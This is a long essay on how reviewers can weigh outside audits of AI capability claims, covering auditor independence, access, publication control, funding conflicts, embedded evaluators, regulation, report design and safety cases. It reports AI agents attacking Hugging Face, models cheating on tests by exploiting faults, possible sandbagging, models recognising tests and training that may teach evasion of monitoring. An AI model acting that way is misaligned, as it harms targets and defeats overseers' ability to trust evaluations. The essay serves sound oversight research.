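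*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, agrees that a novice has little hope of settling the issue herself, because experts are much better trained. Reviewers of AI evaluations are often in a better position. A reviewer who knows no virology can still work out that ten failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate of 26%. If the developer has overlooked this, she learns something about the developer's care as well as about the claim.

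Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know, and can credit an astronomer who predicted it. Some claims about AI become checkable in the same way. If an evaluator says that a model can find unknown flaws in web browsers, others may confirm this within weeks. A meaningful record on catastrophic risk is harder to earn. An auditor who predicted that no model would cause a catastrophe would have been right so far, however little he knew.

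### When a second opinion counts

People tend to be reassured when several experts agree, but Goldman shows that an extra expert may add nothing. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Let H be the claim, X the first expert's acceptance of it and Y the second's. The likelihood ratio for the two together is

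P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The last bracket is what the second expert adds. It equals 1 if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, even if Y agrees only 40% of the time.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can break into a small firm's network, and a team of testers reports that it can. Such teams report this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, so the finding has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her probability to 50%. A second team then agrees.

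| What the second team did | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | Both findings combined | Reviewer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran its own tests, with independent errors | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Had an even chance of copying the first result, and otherwise ran its own tests | 1.5 | 6 | 60% |
| Repeated the first team's result | 1 | 4 | 50% |

The middle row is surprisingly close to the bottom one because a moderate amount of copying removes most of the value of a second opinion. If the model has the ability, the second team agrees 90% of the time (50% by copying and 40% by testing). If the model lacks it, the team still agrees 60% of the time, so agreement is only 1.5 times as likely when the model has the ability.

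A reviewer therefore shouldn't decide by counting the teams on each side. Suppose two teams with separate tests find that a model is dangerous, and ten others find that it isn't, but all ten relied on the same developer's logs. Together, the ten findings may have a likelihood ratio of only 4 to 1 against danger. The other two have a combined ratio of 16 to 1 in favour, so the evidence as a whole still favours danger by 4 to 1.

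Outside evaluators can depend on a developer in ways that are hard to see. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on how to set up its harness, which helped because a poor set-up can hide a model's abilities. But if the guide contained a mistake that weakened the model, every evaluator who followed it would get a low score for the same reason, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

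Auditors who collect no new data can still add something. Goldman describes an expert who listens to another's reasons, thinks of objections the other never considered, and agrees only after answering them. She might have caught a mistake in the reasoning but not one in the data, so a reviewer should expect her agreement to be worth less than a fresh test.

### Three kinds of audit and the access they need

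Auditors can run new tests on a model, review the developer's argument, or examine the developer's practices. Companies and journalists often call all three "evaluation", but each requires a very different kind of access.

Auditors need access to the model to run new tests. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the teams' subjects included hacking, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work. Ordinary customer access is poorly suited to such testing because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also received a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This text can help testers tell whether a model was unable to do a task or didn't try.

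Testers also need time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before release but received four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and says they often need at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

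Suppose a team can make three independent attempts at a task each day, and the model fails them all. After four days the team has 12 failures, which are consistent with a success rate of up to 22%. After 20 days it has 60, and the limit falls to 5%. A short audit probably loses more than this in practice, because testers spend the first days learning how to get good work out of an unfamiliar model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

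Auditors who review an argument may not need access to the model, but they do need the full argument, the data behind it and someone who will answer questions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an example. METR could find the misreported survey answer only with Anthropic's help.

Examining practices requires the most access, because auditors have to see internal records, watch systems at work and talk to staff. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research look at internal records of the incident. Their report revealed much about the scale of the incident, although they described their investigation as brief.

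An audit of a developer's systems can reveal some failures that no test of a model would show. For example, an auditor who checked which of Anthropic's traffic passed through its biological filters might have noticed on the first day that the contractor platforms had no such filters. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It wants to know whether training is teaching models to evade OpenAI's monitoring instead of to behave well, and says outsiders can't find this out by testing a model before release because they would need deep access to internal systems.

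### An audit with a known answer

Overseers can rarely tell whether an audit succeeded, because nobody knows what the auditors missed. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model to have a hidden objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had up to three days to investigate the model.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. They could work with the model's internals and search its training data, and they also talked with the model. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it did not find the objective.

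The result is only limited evidence that access mattered, because only one team had restricted access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the restricted team was one in four. The result therefore favours the importance of access with a likelihood ratio of at most about 4, before we consider how the teams worked. The case is stronger because the successful teams used what the restricted team lacked. The experiment also covered only one model and one planted objective, which may have been easier or harder to find than a real one.

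The objective was an aim rather than a capability, but it matters for judging capability because a model with an undisclosed aim might have a reason to do badly on a test. An evaluator who has only an API (a connection for sending inputs and receiving outputs) can't easily rule that out.

### Who decides what the public reads

An auditor may find a problem and be unable to publish it. Before its pilot with four companies, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), METR sometimes needed a company's approval to publish a report. It accepted that condition again for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that agreed in November to work inside OpenAI, has different terms, quoted in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

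| Audit | Who could stop publication | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, which had to approve the post | Legally, any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No company could block the public report, but each could withdraw without notice before releasing its information | Any non-public information about itself |
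| Apollo's work inside OpenAI | Apollo is to publish two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 Sol post only for confidential material. METR says it did not change the post's conclusions or tone as a result. There is no sign that OpenAI abused its position, and a developer has good reasons to check for leaked secrets. METR still tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. This advice is right, because readers of a reassuring report can't know whether an alarming one would have been published unchanged.

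METR had more freedom in the pilot. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But any company could withdraw silently, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. Suppose 10 of 50 such assessments would reveal a serious problem, and half of those 10 companies withdrew. The public would see 45 reports, 5 of them showing a serious problem, and would estimate the rate at 11% when it was 20%. Readers could correct for this only if they knew how many companies had left.

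METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though a careful author might do that anyway. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which an overseer would want when deciding which company's safeguards need attention first.

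Apollo's terms deal with some of this. Apollo can say when a redaction has made a conclusion harder for readers to assess. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but if OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report that too. Readers can then at least ask about the missing information.

### Money and a small field

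Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how funding may affect expert opinion. It found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups studied equally good drugs, and 38% was the right share of unfavourable conclusions, then at least 33 of every 95 favourable conclusions from company-sponsored studies were wrong. The true figure may be lower, since companies may have sponsored studies of their more promising drugs.

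When a developer pays its auditor, reviewers should give less weight to a favourable report. The payment is no reason to discount an unfavourable one, because the auditor had a financial incentive not to write it.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the auditor Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic is paying for the work directly because it is urgent, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release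 addressed the possible conflict of interest. None of this shows that Faculty's evaluators will go easy on Anthropic, but it does give Accenture a financial reason to want them to.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have come to between $10 million and $50 million for the leading companies, roughly what large American firms pay for financial audits. The plan would also rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

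A fund would end direct payments from AI companies to auditors, but auditors would still depend on the companies for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies but still has reasons to stay on good terms with them. NPR reports that METR works with non-public models and uses companies' products without paying for all the computing power. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with people at the companies. METR disclosed all of this itself and has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

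Ties of this kind are hard to avoid because the field is small, and people who know enough to audit a leading model have often worked with the people who built it. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

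Evaluators may also be biased in the other direction. Goldman warns that a whole research community can overstate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect because the experts they would ask share the bias. Organisations that exist to study dangers from AI could come to see danger too readily. A regulator could partly guard against both biases by consulting evaluators with different funders, as long as those evaluators also use different data.

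### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months with some of the access that employees have. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same with "employee-like access". OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, before it had announced any details of its plan.

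Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators, and said that talking to them was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

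OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

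Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation and the researchers say nobody explained the findings. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to help auditors may well share information that a policy forbids sharing, particularly while the company is still working out what auditors are entitled to hear.

The effect on audits doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Suppose 20 employees know that a test was badly flawed, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it to an auditor. The auditor then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 2%, the auditor's chance falls to 33%. These figures are invented, but they show how much less likely an auditor can be to hear about a flaw, even if nobody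 is forbidden to talk.

### Embedded evaluators

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four assessors, with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what the assessors may have access to, depending on the assessment: versions of models saved during training, source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff.

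Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such subversion. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess its monitoring as well. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

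Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

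An approved list of interviewees could protect employees by making clear that they may talk, which matters after October, but it also lets the company choose whom auditors interview. Auditors learn most from people who know about a problem that nobody thought to ask about, and the company can't list those people if it doesn't know about the problem either. Access to ordinary messages between staff might be more useful than a dozen arranged interviews for finding such problems.

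Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. The programme is also of limited use to a reviewer of capability claims, because OpenAI says the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. They could show whether a model tends to deceive its developers, which would affect how far to trust a low score, but they won't by themselves show whether the model can help make a weapon.

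### What is voluntary and what is law

OpenAI links its programme to the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The one-page accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It lets the companies choose their auditors and negotiate the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies therefore "have all the bargaining power". He said the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

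Several American proposals would have governments license the auditors. Fathom proposes independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that test whether companies meet safety criteria. Freedman argues that without government oversight, such bodies would come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and might start approving whatever they were shown. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, includes a provision for these organisations. In September, California's governor signed two bills, one setting up a framework for them and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported both.

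A registry of auditors could supply the credentials that Goldman's novice looks for. A listing is evidence of skill if the state first tests whether auditors can find planted faults, but a registry that only records names and addresses mainly helps her find auditors.

The European Union's AI Act encourages large developers to use outside evaluators but doesn't generally require it, though Koivula and Tlaie note that the code of practice under the Act requires independent assessment in some circumstances. Under Article 92, the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and unlike a voluntary evaluator, it can fine a company that doesn't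 provide it. The experts it appoints would not have to stay on good terms with the developer to see the model again.

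## How should evaluations be designed and reported so that reviewers can use them?

Few reviewers have the Commission's powers. Most have to judge from what the evaluators did and wrote down, and some gaps are impossible to fill afterwards. For example, if testers decide how to count cheating runs after seeing the results, a reviewer can't know whether different results would have changed that decision, even if the testers disclose it in full. Evaluators therefore have to plan for review before they run any tests.

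No published standard sets out exactly the following order, but it avoids most of these gaps.

1. Name the decision and the reader. A result can change a decision only if someone has identified the decision.
2. State the claim and the threshold, so that nobody can stretch the claim to fit the score.
3. List the assumptions and what would defeat each of them. A reviewer then knows which facts to look for.
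4. Choose the tasks and the number of trials. With too few trials, a model above the threshold can look just like one below it.
5. Bring out the model's best on practice tasks, and record how. Without that record, a low score could mean that the testers barely tried.
6. Fix the rules for scoring cheating, refusals and broken tasks while nobody knows which rule will favour the developer.
7. Run the test and keep every transcript, because reviewers will ask questions that the testers didn't foresee.
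8. Choose between three verdicts: above the threshold, below it, or not determined. Testers who may only answer yes or no will turn an unclear result into one or the other.

### Planning a test of network intrusion

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can carry out a multi-step intrusion into a simulated office network. A release committee of five people, only one of whom knows computer security, must read the results and decide whether to add filters that block hacking requests.

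In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) recommend writing a "context brief" before choosing any metric. The brief lists the people involved, the decision points, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed. It also separates questions that can be answered from a model's outputs from those that require watching the system in use. They wrote for organisations that adopt AI tools, with a rail operator's hiring software as their example, but the practice suits capability tests too. Experts whom Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Audit Cards* said that evaluation reports mostly assume technical readers, and that policymakers often read them only at a high level.

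The claim for this test is that the model, given a command line and three attempts of eight hours each, can reach a marked file on at least 10% of networks built to a written specification. The committee agreed beforehand that a model this capable should have the filters, and it will add them if the probability that the model is this capable exceeds 5%, its break-even point. The plan includes both the 10% threshold for capability and the 5% threshold for the committee's confidence that the model has reached it.

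In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers who use tests as evidence of safety should publish and justify the assumptions behind those tests. For an existing model, these include that the evaluators have considered every relevant way it could cause harm, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

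Failure on a stand-in task is reassuring only if a model that can't do the test task also can't do the dangerous one by any other route. The simulated networks have no staff, so a model that is weak at the technical steps but good at deceiving people could fail the test and still be dangerous. The plan states this limit and leaves deception to a separate test. For a success to indicate real capability, the simulation must not be much easier than a real network, so two outside specialists rate ten randomly chosen networks before the test. A human tester also completes ten of the networks with the same tools, to show that they can be solved.

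Software then draws 60 networks at random from the specification. If the model takes at most one, the testers can rule out a true rate of 10% at the usual 95% level. If it takes eleven or more, they can conclude that the rate is above 10%. Two to ten successes would be inconclusive. With only 29 networks, a single success would stop the testers from ruling out 10%. With 60, it takes at least two, which a nearly harmless model with a true rate of 1% would reach only 12% of the time. The three attempts on each network count as one observation because the attacker in the claim can retry.

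Two engineers spend two weeks on 20 practice networks, using a version of the model without safeguards. They record the prompts and tools they tried, the computing budget and the practice score at the end of each day. If the score is still rising when they run out of time, the reader knows the final result probably understates the model's ability. They also train a copy of the model on the practice networks to see whether that brings out any hidden ability.

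The scoring rules need careful thought because they must cover cheating, refusals and faulty networks. The testers count successes by cheating separately and give a firm verdict only if it would be the same with or without them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on whether these successes were included. If the model refuses, the testers reword the request and try again rather than count a failure. If it still refuses on more than three networks, they can't report that it is below the threshold. Someone who hasn't seen the results checks all the networks for faults and replaces broken ones from a reserve list. If the testers looked for faults only where the model failed, they would remove failures and keep any successes that a fault had made too easy.

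The developer files the plan with an outsider before the first scored run. This seems to be very rare. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of published test results with a field for a link to such a plan, and the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

### A sample report

Suppose the model takes 5 of the 60 networks by genuine means, and 8 more by exploiting a simulation fault that the checker missed. The committee could receive a single page.

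| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Not determined |
| Decision | Whether to add filters for hacking requests before release |
| Claim tested | The model can take at least 10% of simulated office networks, unaided, in three attempts |
| Result | 5 of 60 by genuine means (8%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 18%); 13 of 60 if cheating counts (22%, interval 13% to 34%) |
| Model and set-up | Release candidate 3 without safeguards; standard tools; full settings in an appendix |
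| Elicitation | Two engineers, two weeks, 20 practice networks; the practice score stopped rising on day 8; further training did not raise it |
| Refusals and faults | No refusals; one broken network replaced; one fault found during the test |
| Changes to the plan | None |
| Weakest assumption | Intruders need the technical skills that the simulation tests |
| What would settle it | Repairing the fault and repeating the 8 networks; 6 genuine successes would bring the total to 11 |
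| Expires | When the model gets further training or users get much better tools |
| Withheld from the public | Network designs and transcripts; the regulator has both |
| Testers | The developer's security team; an outside specialist checked the scoring |

The committee should add the filters, even though the verdict is "not determined". If every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, 5 successes in 60 attempts would leave about a 42% chance that the true rate is above 10%, and the committee acts when that chance reaches 5%. A regulator considering a ban might reasonably wait for the repeat, because a ban costs much more than a filter.

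If the model had taken only one network, by genuine means, the verdict would be "below the threshold", and the decision would depend on the elicitation entry. Suppose the committee initially thought there was a 30% chance that the model was capable, and that a capable model takes exactly 10% of such networks while a harmless one takes 1%. If there is a 5% chance that something hid a capable model's ability in every run, the result lowers the committee's probability to 3.0%, and it can leave the filters off. If that chance is 10%, the probability is 5.2%, and the filters go on. A developer who wants to release without filters therefore has to defend the 5% estimate, and its report should give that defence more space than the score.

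With 19 successes counted as genuine, the reviewer doesn't need to ask whether the model tried. Her remaining doubts are about unnoticed cheating and the realism of the simulation. She can nearly rule out enough cheating to matter by reading ten of the 19 successful transcripts, chosen at random. The genuine total would drop below eleven only if at least nine of the 19 were false, and the chance that ten random picks would then all be genuine is about 1 in 92,000. If all ten are genuine, she can conclude that the model takes over between about 21% and 44% of such simulated networks. This doesn't show that it would break into the same share of real firms, but the committee had already agreed to act on the simulation.

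### What the reporting proposals add

Several groups have proposed what an evaluation report should contain. Of the proposals covered here, only Barnett and Thiergart's includes a penalty. They want regulation that would halt development if a developer's assumptions are missing or badly justified. They also list seven assumptions behind forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs appear long enough before a dangerous ability for testers to catch them. They think several of the seven can't be justified at present.

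Staufer and colleagues describe an audit card that records who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for who chose and paid the auditors. None of the reports listed conditions that would make its findings out of date, so the sample report has an "expires" line.

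The STREAM standard covers a narrower subject, benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk, in much more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting for developers to imitate. Reed and two colleagues (2025) then used STREAM to examine the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were all published before the standard existed.

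Government institutes have also begun to agree on the minimum that evaluators should report. ISED, Canada's innovation department, wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for a series by an international network of AI institutes. It asks evaluators to report a test's purpose and method, the exact system tested, the limits on interpretation, any conflicts of interest, and a confidence interval with almost every score. ISED describes its advice as consistent with, but broader than, NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 American draft on automated tests.

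Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models send a model report to the Commission's AI Office. The main addition is that an official body reads the report and can demand more information. Staufer and colleagues scored the AI Act together with the code's third draft and found that the two documents required or recommended reporting on all nine items in an audit card. None of the other five regulations they examined covered more than two items.

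Evaluation Cards start from results that are already public, so evaluators don't have to fill in a new form. Software collects the published scores, flags what is missing, and presents this in one view for researchers and another for policymakers. Researchers see the names of missing settings, while policymakers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

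The cards show that the public record is thin. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a minimal list, which covers randomness and the limit on output length, plus a few more items for tests of agents. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings on average and the developers' contained none. Only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases.

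These figures may somewhat understate how much developers disclose. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so it could lack a setting that a developer published only in a long system card. But a reviewer who sees the score on a leaderboard also lacks that setting.

| Proposal | Main reader | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Thiergart | Regulators and outside experts | Assumptions with reasons, and a halt if the reasons fail |
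| Staufer and colleagues | Anyone who relies on an audit | The auditors' identity, access, pay and review |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Specialists who check developers' reports | Detailed criteria for one field, with examples |
| ISED | Different audiences for different details | A common minimum, and advice on what to withhold |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Teams that run automated tests | Practices for that kind of test |
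| EU code of practice | The AI Office | A report to a body with legal powers |
| Reuel and colleagues | Researchers and policymakers | Automatic flags for missing details |

An evaluator can also publish its findings itself. To keep its results from being taken out of context, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. It also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind.

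### Joining results into a safety case

A release decision usually depends on several results, and even good reports on each one don't show how they fit together. A safety case combines the results into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

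Suppose the model took over one of the 60 networks. The developer's main claim is that releasing the model without filters won't noticeably increase break-ins at small firms, and this depends on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes fewer than 10% of the simulated networks | 1 of 60 | It mentioned being tested in 9 of 180 runs |
| A model that fails here couldn't break into a real firm alone | Specialists rated the simulation easier than real networks | The simulation has no staff to deceive |
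| It would give a human intruder little help | A small trial found no significant uplift | The interval includes a large effect |
| The developer would notice serious misuse and could respond | Monitoring caught planted cases | The planted cases were simple |

The third column matters because the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed. If a case includes no counter-evidence, the author probably didn't look for any.

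A reviewer can challenge the evidence, for example by finding transcripts in which the tools had stopped working. She can also accept the evidence but dispute that it supports the claim. For example, a trial with a wide interval doesn't establish that the model gives little help, even if the developer ran it honestly. Or she can present her own evidence against a claim, such as a report that a customer used a similar model in a real intrusion. But she should first ask whether the four claims would be enough if they were all true. Here they don't cover theft of the model, which matters because a thief could run it without any monitoring.

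She should also work out how her doubts combine. If she is 95% sure of each claim and they could fail independently, she should be only about 81% sure that all four hold. The developer might respond with a second argument, such as a written test on which the model showed little knowledge of hacking. A second argument helps only to the extent that it could fail for different reasons than the first, and a model that held back on the networks would probably hold back on the written test too.

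### OpenAI's proposal for training

Safety cases usually concern release, but a model can do harm while it is still in training, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

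The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the recommended practices. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test whether models can escape their sandboxes, and monitor agents live. They should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for instance in write-once accounts. They should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set the levels of recognition that would block a run.

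Two of these practices would directly help reviewers of capability claims. If transcripts cannot be altered, a reviewer can trust that they show what happened. Setting a blocking level for test recognition is similar to deciding in advance when a low score counts as "not determined". However, a developer who tracks test recognition only when models state it could end up selecting models that recognise tests without saying so.

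According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. Managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and some are responsible for the training they could veto, so they have incentives both to stop a run and to let it continue.

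By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Outside assessors are to complement the safety cases, and Mowshowitz quotes a commitment by Apollo to list the questions it couldn't assess, in effect publishing its own "not determined" verdicts. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the September guidelines would be enough, but that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so even a perfect safety case for a training run would not show that the finished model was safe to release.

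### Keeping some of it secret

A full report on the network test could teach people to attack networks and would leak the test to future models. ISED acknowledges both dangers. It recommends openness by default, but with different amounts of detail for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix.

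*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly sorts the contents of biological evaluations by who may see them. Main findings and a study's limitations can go to the public, in-depth methods and full accounts of the feared attack go to trusted networks, and private datasets and a model's specific vulnerabilities stay private.

Readers of the public version have to take more on trust, but not everything. ISED suggests that evaluators who withhold questions should still explain how they made and validated them, and perhaps publish artificial examples. Evaluators can also publish part of a test and withhold the rest as a control. If a later model scores 80% on the public part and 50% on an equally hard secret part, the public questions have probably leaked into its training data. ISED argues that evaluators would have to withhold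 a large share of the questions to reduce the danger much, because developers can generate training data that resembles the published ones.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that the right disclosure tier for many items may depend on the result. This is reasonable because the method behind a failed attack is safer to publish than the method behind a successful one. But readers would then see full details of reassuring results and only summaries of alarming ones. An evaluator can limit this bias by always publishing the verdict and by listing what it withheld and who has seen that material, as the sample report does.

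### Forms filled in without thought

ISED warns that rigid templates can encourage gaming. A report can also score well on a form without the work being good. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report that openly stated and justified the lack of outside review would have earned full marks for review, because they were measuring openness rather than the quality of the work, as they acknowledged. The completeness score in Evaluation Cards has the same limit. Reuel and colleagues avoid grades and rankings, but their pages display the share of a model's results that is fully documented, and a developer could raise that share by filling in settings without running a better test.

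Some entries, such as "What would settle it", are harder to fill in thoughtlessly because the author has to understand the test. A reviewer can also pick her own transcripts and compare them with what the author wrote. Long forms take time, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge is scarce for small teams and short audits. Testers can save time by having software log settings as each run starts, so that they only have to write the few entries that need judgement.

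### Good reports of bad tests

Fuller reporting lets a reader discover faults in an evaluation, but can't remove them. If a test's answers had leaked, the score would be worthless even if the developer documented every detail of the test. EvalEval, the coalition behind Evaluation Cards, makes the same point in *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, which says the cards don't certify any model as safe and can't replace an audit.

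Barnett and Thiergart are stricter. They say that if a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the tests themselves, and that for high-risk systems the assumptions should hold with very high probability. But they also think nobody currently knows how to justify assuming full elicitation for harm that a model does on its own. Applied strictly, their rule would stop the development of any high-risk model whose safety case needs that assumption. They may regard this as the right outcome, but an overseer who doesn't can estimate the probability that the assumption is false, as the committee did with its 5% and 10%, and check whether the decision would still hold. This is less safe, because the probability may be little more than a guess, but it shows everyone which guess the decision depends on.

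### Trials on actual reviewers

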